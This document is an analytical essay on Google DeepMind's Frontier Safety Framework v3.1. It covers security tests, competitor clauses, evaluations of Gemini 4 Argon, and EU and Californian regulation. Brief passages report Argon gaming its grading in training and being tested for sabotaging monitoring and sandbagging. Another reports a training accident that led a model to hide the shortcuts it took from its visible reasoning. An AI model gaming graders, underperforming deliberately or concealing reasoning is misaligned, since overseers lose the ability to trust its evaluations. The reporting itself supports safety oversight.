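Version 3.1 keeps the condition and adds the words "based on mitigations already in place". The addition may only clarify what "they" refers to in "if they match or exceed", which was unclear in version 3.0. It could also be read as a separate example, in which the company looks at the security it already has and finds it adequate, although that would hardly be a test.

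Google DeepMind also changed its grounds for lowering a recommended security level. Under version 2.0, it might do so if a model was no more capable than widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under version 3.0 and later, it might do so if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Under version 2.0, the case for lowering the security level depended on evidence about danger. If people had used similar models widely without severe consequences, the company might have set the CCL too low. The later versions instead consider whether better protection would achieve much, so a lower level can be justified even if the danger is proven. Suppose criminals stole the weights of a competitor's public, CBRN-capable model and used them in an attack. Under version 2.0, the attack would have counted against lowering the level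 for an equally capable Google model, but under the later versions the competitor's poor security could count in favor of lowering it.

### The security test in logical form

Under version 3.1, a model at a CCL passes the security test if at least one of these statements is true:

- **R:** its security reaches the recommended level.
- **A:** Google DeepMind otherwise judges its security adequate.
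- **O:** Google DeepMind judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The rule is "R or A or O", so reaching the recommended level is sufficient but not necessary. A model fails only if R, A and O are all false, which means that no model can fail unless the company itself concludes that its security is inadequate. The sentence in Google DeepMind's document could also mean that O is an example of A, but the same models would pass.

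For a CBRN-capable model, where the recommended level is 2+, the rule works out as follows:

| Security of Google's model | Security of similar models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2+ | Any | Passes |
| Level 2 | Level 2 | Can pass because it matches the others |
| Level 2 | Level 3 | Can still pass if Google DeepMind finds another reason to call it adequate |
| None, because Google publishes the weights | Any | Can pass if Google DeepMind judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |

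The row with competitors at level 3 shows that their security does not set a minimum for Google's. Matching them is only an example of what might make security adequate. If every other developer moved to level 3, Google could no longer use that example to justify a lower level, but the rule would not require it to follow them.

The comparison is also loose, because Google DeepMind does not specify whether its security must match the best, the typical or the weakest among its competitors. Suppose four competitors have similar models, one secured at level 1, one at level 2 and two at level 3. A Google model at level 2 would be more secure than one of them, as secure as another and less secure than the other two. The competitors' models also don't have to be public, so Google DeepMind could compare its security with that of a model that only its developer has seen.

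If two companies both used this rule, they could both be at level 2, or both at level 1, and each could cite the other. Any level passes as long as they share it, so the industry can't use the comparison to determine how much security a dangerous model needs.

GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says in its subtitle that the company now "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks". The review welcomes level 2+ but does not discuss the alternatives to reaching it. "Recommends" would be more accurate than "commits". The review's broader complaint, that the Framework still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability, applies well to this rule. A governance function has to approve the remaining risk for deployment safeguards, but for security the Framework says only "we assess", without specifying who does so.

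The alternatives have the largest effect on training. In its December 2025 survey, which used version 3.0, METR counted Google DeepMind among eight developers whose policies include conditions for halting development. Adequate security is the only explicit condition on further training, so the company can keep training a model at a CCL as long as it considers its own security adequate.

The TCLs have no recommended level. For the "stealth and situational awareness" TCL, which covers models that might be able to get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control, the rule is just "A or O".

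### Why a benefit from open release does not excuse weak security

The open-release alternative makes sense if Google publishes the weights, since there is then nothing left to steal. But the Frontier Safety Framework refers to a judgment about open release and doesn't say the release must happen. Under a literal reading, a model could pass even if Google kept the weights private and protected them poorly.

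That would be a mistake, because theft and publication have different benefits. Suppose publishing a model would do 8 units of good, through research and new products, and 5 units of harm. Publication would be worthwhile, but if a criminal group stole the model and kept it, the world might suffer much of the harm and get almost none of the good. The company presumably intends the alternative for models it will release, and could make this clear by adding a few words.

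Once a model with a dangerous ability is available to download, other developers can argue that protecting similar models achieves little.

### When one company's security makes no difference

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it, such as clean air. Weight security is a public good because a potential victim of a biological attack is safer if the attackers cannot steal a capable model, no matter which company paid to protect it. That safety may also depend on the least secure developer, since attackers need to steal a capable model from only one company.

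The following figures are illustrative. Two companies have equally capable models. A thief who tries to steal a model has a 30% chance of succeeding in a given year if security is weak and a 5% chance if it is strong. The table gives the chance that at least one model is stolen.

| What thieves do | Both companies weak | One strong, one weak | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only the weaker target | 30% | 30% | 5% |
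| Try both, with independent results | 51% | 33.5% | 9.75% |

If thieves attack only the weaker target, the first company to upgrade pays for better security without any benefit to society, because the thieves go to the other company. The second upgrade brings the whole reduction, from 30% to 5%. Google DeepMind's claim of "limited social utility" is most clearly right in this situation.

If thieves target both companies, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, when security is weak at both. Upgrading security at one company raises this to 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%, and upgrading it at both raises it to 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The first upgrade therefore lowers the risk of at least one theft by 17.5 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 23.75. A company that acts alone gets about three-quarters of the benefit it would get if the other company were already secure.

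Which row is closer to reality depends on the thief. A hacker who sends out fake login pages and moves on when nobody falls for them will end up breaking into the weaker company. An intelligence agency with money for several operations can target both companies.

The public-good argument gets stronger as the number of companies grows. If five other companies had equally capable models under weak security, and all the models were attacked independently, an upgrade by the sixth company would reduce the total risk only from about 88% to 84%. If one equally capable model were free to download, the upgrade would not reduce the risk of someone getting the ability.

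### When it makes a large difference

In these calculations, the first theft does all the damage. That is reasonable if the thief posts the weights online. If thieves keep what they steal, a second theft gives the model to another group, which may have different plans for it. When thieves try both companies in the example, the expected number of thefts a year is 0.6 with weak security at both, 0.35 after one upgrade and 0.1 after two. Each upgrade lowers the expected number by 0.25 a year, regardless of what the other company does. To the extent that harm grows with the number of groups that have the model, the case for waiting for others to upgrade disappears.

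The argument also fails for a company that is well ahead. If only Google's model has the dangerous ability, a thief has only one target. Better security then cuts the risk from 30% to 5%, however careless other companies are with their less capable models. If a competitor with weak security catches up a year later, Google's security will mainly have delayed the thief by a year. That delay can still be valuable, and Google DeepMind's own reasoning about cyberattacks relies on defenders having the opportunity to adapt.

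The first developer to reach a CCL is in this position, at least briefly. To its credit, Google DeepMind limits the comparison to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles, so the first developer could not honestly rely on it. That developer would have to reach the recommended level or find another reason to call its security adequate, and the rule is weak because it allows any other reason.

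A developer's lead matters most when its model can automate AI research, because a copy of the best such model would be worth more to a thief than a copy of the next best. But if several models could set off rapid AI progress, a theft of any of them might be catastrophic, and level 4 security at one company would leave the others exposed. Google DeepMind is therefore right that the whole field needs strong security here, but it doesn't follow that the leading developer can wait to secure its own model.

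Some of the threats that security is meant to stop do not depend on what other developers do. If someone tampered with the weights of a Gemini model, the harm would reach Google's users through Google's products, and another company's poor security would not reduce it. The same is true of the harm from a model copying itself out of Google's control, a risk the company lists as a further reason for security at the AI research thresholds.

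The public-good argument therefore supports a fairly narrow exception, for cases where thieves could easily get the stolen ability elsewhere. But Google DeepMind's rule applies the comparison to security as a whole.

### The fear of falling behind

Another argument for making security depend on what competitors do is that strong security slows researchers down. If a careful company accepts the slowdown and its competitors do not, a careless company may end up building the most powerful models.

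Anthropic substantially changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now holds that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. It dropped its commitment to pause and turned some protections, including RAND's SL4, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower any protection already in place.

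The public-good argument is that a company acting alone achieves little. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that such a company may do harm, even if its security works perfectly. Google DeepMind comes close to this claim when it weighs security against "costs to innovation", but it does not say that losing ground to a competitor would itself be dangerous.

The argument depends on how burdensome the security is. It is plausible for level 4, which may mean letting far fewer people work with the weights. It is much less plausible for level 2+, since running background checks and keeping an incident response team on duty at night are unlikely to make a company lose its place at the frontier.

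It also depends on the company being more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all act on that belief, they may all put off expensive security.

GovAI described its initial reaction to Anthropic's changes as "rather negative". Comparisons with competitors can also lower standards, as Williams and Stelling and their colleagues warned, and the danger is greater for security because most security measures are secret. A company can't easily find out whether a competitor would notice an employee copying the weights, so it may have to guess, and it has an interest in underestimating the competitor's security.

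The best defense of conditional commitments is that they can be more believable than unconditional ones. A company that promises level 4 regardless of what others do may abandon the promise as soon as it becomes expensive. If five companies each promise to adopt level 4 once the other four have agreed to do so, each can adopt it without fearing that it will fall behind. Countries often approach arms control this way.

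A conditional commitment can work this way only if it creates a duty when the condition is met and the parties have a way to check one another. Google DeepMind's rule provides neither. Competitors' weak security can justify weak security at Google, but the company does not promise to adopt level 4 if the others do. Its statement that the whole field must adopt this level could begin such an agreement, but at present it is only a recommendation.

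### What other companies allow themselves

By contrast, a commitment in Anthropic's policy can oblige the company to improve its security when a competitor's is better. As GovAI describes version 3.0, Anthropic will match a competitor's protections if they are more effective than its own and it can implement them at a similar cost. The "similar cost" condition leaves Anthropic some room not to match them, since the protections that matter most at level 4 are expensive. Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors and opened with Anthropic's recommendations for industry-wide safety.

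Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still listed by METR that December, allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

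The last condition is an improvement on "match or exceed", which two companies can both satisfy at any level of protection, however low. If both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could use the other's equally weak safeguards as an excuse, because they cannot each be more protective than the other.

Meta makes the comparison earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need special treatment. In the framework that METR quotes, Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe. If people could already carry out the scenario with a competitor's model, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. The model might then stay below the threshold, and Meta would not have to consider lowering its protections. But if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta says it will stop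 developing the model.

OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological and chemical threshold by comparing the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 cannot change the baseline. Competitors' releases also cannot change Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI, though they may still make the security test easier for its models to pass.

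| Company | What triggers the clause | What follows | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (version 3.1) | Similar models have equal or weaker security | It can accept less than the recommended level | No duty to announce it |
| Anthropic (version 3.0, as GovAI describes it) | A competitor has more effective protections at a similar cost | It must match them | Risk Reports give an overall assessment of its risks |
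| OpenAI (April 2025) | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | It can reduce its safeguards but must stay more protective than the other developer | It must acknowledge the change publicly |
| Meta (as METR quoted it in 2025) | A model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | The model may stay below the threshold | The definition of the threshold includes no duty to announce it |

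Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest of these to use. OpenAI would have to prove a claim about its competitor, keep stronger protections than that competitor, and tell the public. Google DeepMind only has to make a judgment, and its security only has to match that of other developers.

### Whether Google has used the condition

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced that it has ever accepted a model's security based on a comparison with competitors. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence about whether it has done so, because it has not committed to announcing such decisions. It aims to tell governments about unmitigated risks, but that aim would probably not cover these cases, because it would have judged the model's security adequate.

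Google has a good reason not to announce immediately that a model has less protection than it recommends, since thieves could use that information. It could instead tell a government body or an auditor at once, and publish the information after closing the gap. For models that did reach the recommended level, it could say so in each model's safety report. If a report lacked this statement, readers would then know that the model had passed in some other way.

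## How the tests were applied to Gemini models

For more than two years, Google DeepMind had little need to apply its test for misuse safeguards. Several Gemini models crossed alert thresholds, but Google did not classify any of them as having reached a CCL, so the Framework did not require a misuse safety case. That changed in autumn 2026, when Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the CCLs for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

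### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first cyber alert

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and assessed it under version 2.0 of the Framework. That version had separate cyber CCLs for autonomy (attacks the model could carry out itself) and uplift (help for human attackers). The model reached neither CCL but crossed the alert threshold for uplift, according to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

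The autonomy tests were mainly "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Google used an undergraduate-level set, a graduate-level set that it wrote itself, and a professional-level set from the training company Hack the Box. To test uplift, it used eight challenges that covered scouting a target, building hacking tools, using them, and avoiding detection. These tests measure what the model can do alone, so Google still had to judge how much that ability would help a human attacker, who may already have some of the skills and lack others.

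Google responded to the alert by planning more frequent cyber tests and faster work on safeguards. Crossing an alert threshold only requires a response plan, so Google did not have to show that the existing safeguards were sufficient.

The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Barrett and colleagues reviewed concerned misalignment, so it had no bearing on whether refusals and monitoring would stop a human attacker.

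### The dispute over missing documentation

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which it normally reports a model's limitations and safety results. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of the commitments Google made at the Seoul summit. Google had promised "public transparency" about how it carried out its safety evaluations, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It had also promised to share more detailed information with its home government and to explain outsiders' role in assessing risk.

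Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that fuller documentation would follow when the model became generally available. A short model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. In its statement to Fortune, Google did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

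A violation is hard to prove because the relevant passages of the pledge set no deadline. But the defense that the model was experimental is weak, because the public was already using it and the label would not have made a dangerous ability any less dangerous.

The "experimental" label also mattered under the Framework, because version 2.0 required approval of a safety case only before general availability. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a misuse CCL, Google could have released it to the public as an experimental model without that approval.

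### Alerts for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3

The first CBRN alert came in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons longer before it answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. Google added safeguards as a precaution while it continued testing.

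Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro that November under version 3.0 and concluded that the model had reached no CCL, though it had again passed the cyber alert threshold. The result was the same in February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (the model's number is unrelated to version 3.1 of the Framework). ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a service that tracks companies' policies, reports that the model passed the cyber alert threshold but remained below the CCL, with safeguards still active.

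These alerts gave staff time to prepare, as alerts are meant to. The first cyber alert came about 18 months before Google announced Argon, and the first CBRN alert about 14 months before. The alerts served their purpose if Google used that time to build and test safeguards.

The alerts were less useful for showing how close a model was to a CCL. Once three models in a row have crossed the same cyber threshold, staff can't tell from another crossing whether the next model will be slightly better or will reach the CCL. The gap between models can also be large. On a general index of AI ability, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30, one of Google's smaller Flash models at 41, and Argon at 53. The index doesn't specifically measure weapons knowledge or hacking, but a jump of that size could take Google's models from an alert to well beyond a CCL in one release.

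Google used outside testers for Gemini 3 Pro but did not name them. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that readers could not check whether the testers were reputable or included government institutes. He suggested that known testers confirm the basic facts on the day of release and publish their detailed findings later. This seems reasonable, since a tester's failure to break the safeguards is reassuring only if the tester was skilled. Google could protect individual testers by naming only their organizations.

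### Argon's restricted release

Google announced Argon on September 30, 2026, in the post *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense. The company withheld it from the public at first. The initial users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

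Vetting replaced some of the usual safeguards for these users. A defender looking for flaws in hospital software sends many of the same requests as an attacker, so a model that refused all of them would be of little use to defenders. But an attacker can steal a vetted user's account. If 200 organizations had access and each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. A safety case for such a program would therefore need to cover how well users protect their accounts and how quickly Google notices unusual activity.

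On October 13, thirteen days after the announcement, Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google published a post about its safety work the same day, whereas the public had to wait weeks for such information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The vetted defenders had access to Argon before the post appeared.

Google does not appear to have announced conditions for ending the restricted stage. Thirteen days may have been enough to fix problems that the defenders found. Google may instead have completed the safety work before September 30 and planned the two stages from the start, mainly to give defenders a head start. Only in the first case could the restricted release have changed the decision about the public one.

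### What the capability tests found

Google concluded that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber CCLs, which is weaker than finding that it had. The Framework has no separate category for this uncertainty. Google said it had prepared safety cases, which version 3.1 requires only for a model at a CCL, so it seems to have treated the thresholds as reached. This was the cautious choice, because if Google had waited for proof, it could have put the model on sale without a safety case while still running tests.

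Press accounts reported that Argon solved all 12 of a set of simulated cyberattacks, while the previous generation solved five. This is a large improvement, but a perfect score leaves Argon's ability uncertain. With a true success rate of 78% on attacks of this kind, Argon would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 12. The result also doesn't show whether a model barely solved the hardest attack or could solve much harder ones. A company with only this result could not easily show that a model was below the CCL.

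A simulation can also overstate the danger, because a simulated network often has nobody defending it, while real companies may have staff who notice an intruder and respond. A model's success on every simulated attack is therefore a good reason to require a safety case, but it doesn't prove that the model would cause severe harm.

Google's staff had to consider whether Argon was deliberately underperforming on the CBRN tests. Google DeepMind's report on the model covers this possibility, along with evaluation awareness, in a section of the CBRN assessment. If a model recognizes a test and answers badly on purpose, a low score doesn't measure its ability. This would matter most for a model that appeared to be safely below a threshold, and matters less once Google has decided to act as if the model had reached the CCL.

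According to its headings, the same report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved. Both can be true if the work humans still do limits the overall speed. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including four weeks of coding, and AI cuts the coding to one week. The project then takes seven weeks, so making coding four times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. The overall speed could rise quickly once AI can also do the remaining tasks, so the automation of components is worth tracking separately.

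### How Google tested the safeguards

Google DeepMind tested both the coverage of Argon's misuse safeguards and their robustness to attack. Both tests are necessary because a filter could catch every plainly worded request about a virus and still fail when a user disguises the request.

The coverage tests had sections for cybersecurity and all of CBRN, while the robustness tests had sections for cybersecurity and only chemical and biological harm. This narrower focus is defensible if a model helps attackers most in those two areas, since radiological and nuclear weapons also require materials that are hard to get. But a safety case for the full CBRN domain would need to include that argument explicitly.

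According to press accounts, outside testers' biological jailbreaks unlocked less than 1% of sub-tasks, the smaller steps into which testers divide a dangerous project. This measure is more informative than whether a jailbreak got any forbidden answer, because it distinguishes a harmless fragment from a full set of instructions. It also fits Google DeepMind's decision to evaluate the severity of jailbreaks as well as resistance to them.

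The meaning of "less than 1%" still depends on how the successes were distributed. Suppose testers tried each of 200 jailbreaks on 50 sub-tasks, and 50 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.5%. If 50 different jailbreaks each unlocked one sub-task, an attacker would have to find and combine many of them. If a single jailbreak unlocked all 50, anyone who found it would have help with the entire project. The average would be the same in both cases, so reviewers would also need to know the result for the most successful jailbreak.

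A rate that counts all sub-tasks equally would also not reflect that some matter more than others. Help with ordering common equipment might save an attacker an afternoon, while help with the step where most amateurs fail could decide whether the project succeeds.

Without a limit set in advance, it is also unclear what result would have stopped the release. Less than 1% may well be low enough, but a result of 3% might have led Google to delay the launch, or the reviewers might have accepted that too.

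### Evidence about control of the model

Google also examined whether Argon might undermine human oversight. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Google also described a training accident that affects how far such evidence can be trusted. It had penalized a model for taking shortcuts, and by mistake the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

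Any safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning has to describe the model's training as well as the monitoring results, because the absence of concerning reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to leave it out. Google deserves credit for publishing an example that makes one of its own methods look fragile.

### Comparisons with rivals

Google's claims about Argon's abilities would make it hard to argue that releasing it added little risk because other models were just as capable. Google wrote in its October launch post that Argon outperformed "other frontier models". The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an AI-written audit of the launch, found that Argon led outright on 13 of the 19 rows in Google's comparison table, tied on one and trailed on five.

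The argument gets more support from Artificial Analysis, which gave Argon the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so at least one other model was about as capable in general. But version 3.1's example of low marginal risk also requires the other model to have few mitigations, and neither comparison measured safeguards. The Stochastic Parrot searched the text of Argon's model card and three of Google's posts for nine rival model names and found none, because the names appeared only in images. The search did not cover the safety report, but it suggests that Google's main public case for the release did not depend on a named rival being easier to misuse.

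### What Google disclosed

| Item | Gemini 2.5 and 3 families | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold finding | Alerts for cyber and, with Deep Think, CBRN; no model classified as at a CCL | Biological and cyber CCLs not ruled out |
| Criterion for accepting misuse safeguards | The CCL test did not apply | Version 3.1's "acceptable level" of risk |
| Limit set in advance | None apparent | None apparent |
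| Comparison with rivals | None apparent for safeguards | Capability scores; no rival named in the model card's text |
| Security level claimed for the weights | None apparent | None apparent |
| Who approved the safeguards | No misuse safety case to approve | No named body apparent |
| Safety case released | One for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about misalignment | Google said it had prepared them, but does not appear to have released them |

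Most of the gaps for the older models are consistent with the Framework, which required no misuse safety case and recommended no security level for a model below every CCL. The gaps for Argon matter more, because it is the first Gemini model for which Google appears to have needed the whole procedure.

The missing security level is the easiest omission to fix, because one sentence could say that Argon met the recommended level, if it did. That level was 2+ if Google treated Argon as being at the biological and cyber CCLs. Google DeepMind's report has sections on training, filters, monitoring, account enforcement and trusted access, but no heading in its chapters on mitigations and misuse mentions a security level for the weights.

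The absence of the safety cases is more understandable, because a full biological one would be very useful to attackers. Such gaps are also common in the industry. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents and the related frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It argues that these documents become the public account of a model's safety, while the evidence that matters most to a decision can remain inside the company. Google could publish the main claims of Argon's safety cases, the result for the worst jailbreak and the level of risk that its reviewers accepted without describing any of the attacks.

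## What laws, auditors and other industries add

Google chose what to tell the public about Argon, but regulators can demand more. European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and Google has agreed with the US government to hire an outside auditor. These requirements mostly make the company set its own standard and defend it to someone else. The main exception is security, where an EU code specifies the attackers a developer must plan for.

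### Risk criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to deal with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models, but doesn't explain in detail how. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one voluntary way to comply, though following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google decided to sign in July 2025 while criticizing the Code's effect on European competitiveness. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google as a signatory.

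Companies that sign must explain in their frameworks how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, they must define risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Companies must also justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

Google DeepMind's capability levels look like such tiers, but version 3.1 may not meet either condition. The Framework attaches no number to "severe", so it is hard to measure whether a model adds expected harm at a "severe scale". Version 3.1 also has only one CCL for CBRN and one for cyber. If Argon has reached both, which Google could not rule out, the published Framework has no unreached tier for either risk. Google may have defined higher tiers privately, since under the Code, the EU's AI Office gets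 an unredacted framework and companies can publish a summary. But the published version doesn't describe the next dangerous step in either domain or the safeguards it would require.

The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a company will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and estimates the actual risk at 1 in 15,000. If the estimate could be too low by a factor of two, the true risk might be 1 in 7,500, which is above the limit, so the model should fail. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that understate its abilities, and for attackers who get around the safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Framework lists many of the same factors, and both documents refer to safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". But under the Framework an assessment "could" consider this possibility, while the Code requires the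 margin to account for it.

Without a numerical limit, it is hard to check whether a margin is large enough. The Code leaves the same gap as the Framework because it lets companies estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and its glossary doesn't define "acceptable". METR (2025) published a template for companies that draws mainly on the Code, but cautioned that it does not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal framework.

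Under the Code, a company must send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the EU market. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the margin, list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. For Argon, such a report would cover much of what Google left out of its public documents.

The Code also has stricter rules than the Framework on when a company must stop. A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must act before proceeding, and must withdraw or recall the model if necessary. The Framework has no equivalent rule for a model already on sale.

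### When another model counts as a reason

Under the Code, a company can skip some work, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The conditions are in an appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The reference model must normally have completed the full risk process with an acceptable result. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and must not create materially different dangers. Argon could hardly qualify with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its reference model, because Argon is much more capable.

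Under Google DeepMind's Framework, a competitor's weak safeguards can support a release, whereas under the Code, a model with unacceptable risks cannot be a reference model. The Code also requires the company to know enough about the reference model to assess it fully, which includes having the weights if the model is another developer's. Google is unlikely to have the weights of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

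One generous exception is that a model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be a reference without having completed the process, provided there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code does not forbid marginal-risk arguments in the main decision, and it suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. But Google would have to justify such an argument to the AI Office, which could ask whether attackers would switch to another model.

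### The attackers a developer must plan for

Each company that signs must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses are meant to stop. Samwald and colleagues require the goal to cover at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these external threats as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This definition almost exactly matches RAND's OC3 class, the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop.

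The Code probably influenced Security Level 2+, which Google DeepMind designed against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". Most of the level's examples also have counterparts in the Code's appendix, including background checks, red-teaming and inspecting training data for tampering. Two months after the Code appeared, version 3.0 still recommended level 2. The timing of the change also fits, because Google DeepMind raised the level in April 2026, less than four months before the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for these models. Google DeepMind has not given the Code as its reason, but the Code would explain why the company went beyond level 2 for CBRN, which its stated reasoning about low-resourced attackers does not explain.

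The Code is stricter than the Framework in several ways:

| | Framework, version 3.1 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a threshold | All models with systemic risk, though measures can be phased in as capabilities grow |
| Specific measures | Examples that level 2+ "may include" | Listed measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives |
| Other developers' weak security | Can help justify a lower level | No exemption, unless a more capable model is free to download |
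| Who receives the explanation | No duty to explain | The AI Office |

The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

The Code specifies which attackers a company's defenses must stop, but not how often. Two companies could therefore have the same Security Goal even if one's defenses would stop 60% of these attackers' operations and the other's would stop 99%.

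### What the Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a company for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*), so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €300 billion would be €9 billion. Supplying misleading information is also grounds for a fine, so a company that exaggerated its safeguards to the AI Office would take a serious risk.

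The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients in her comments for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so it is unclear whether Google was one of them.

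The Commission could use these powers to set a level of acceptable risk indirectly. If Google argued that an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year was acceptable and the Commission demanded stronger safeguards, other developers would learn that 1 in 1,000 was too high. After several decisions, they might have a good idea of the limit. This would work only if the Commission published its reasoning. It does not appear to have made such a decision about any model yet.

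The EU AI Office may also lack the staff to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies in an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, opened after their AI agents hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

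### California and the duty to keep one's word

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little money for Google, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules could cost it much more.

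SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These thresholds are more precise than the Framework's "severe harm", but the law sets no maximum probability for such an incident. Developers choose how to assess whether their safeguards are adequate and must describe their method.

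The law is easiest to apply when a framework contains a definite promise. Version 3.1 contains some, but its central test is a judgment:

| What Google might do with a model at the CBRN CCL | Would it break the published Framework? |
|---|---|
| Release it publicly without the governance function's approval | Yes |
| Release it publicly without a safety case | Yes |
| Release it after reviewers sincerely judged the risk acceptable, though most outside experts disagree | Probably not |
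| Keep training it with security below level 2+, having judged that security adequate | Probably not |

The attorney general might still win a case like those in the last two rows by showing that the judgment was a sham, for example that reviewers approved the model without reading the safety case. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could therefore break this rule by claiming that its reviewers had found a risk acceptable when they had not. An honest but bad judgment would be much harder to challenge.

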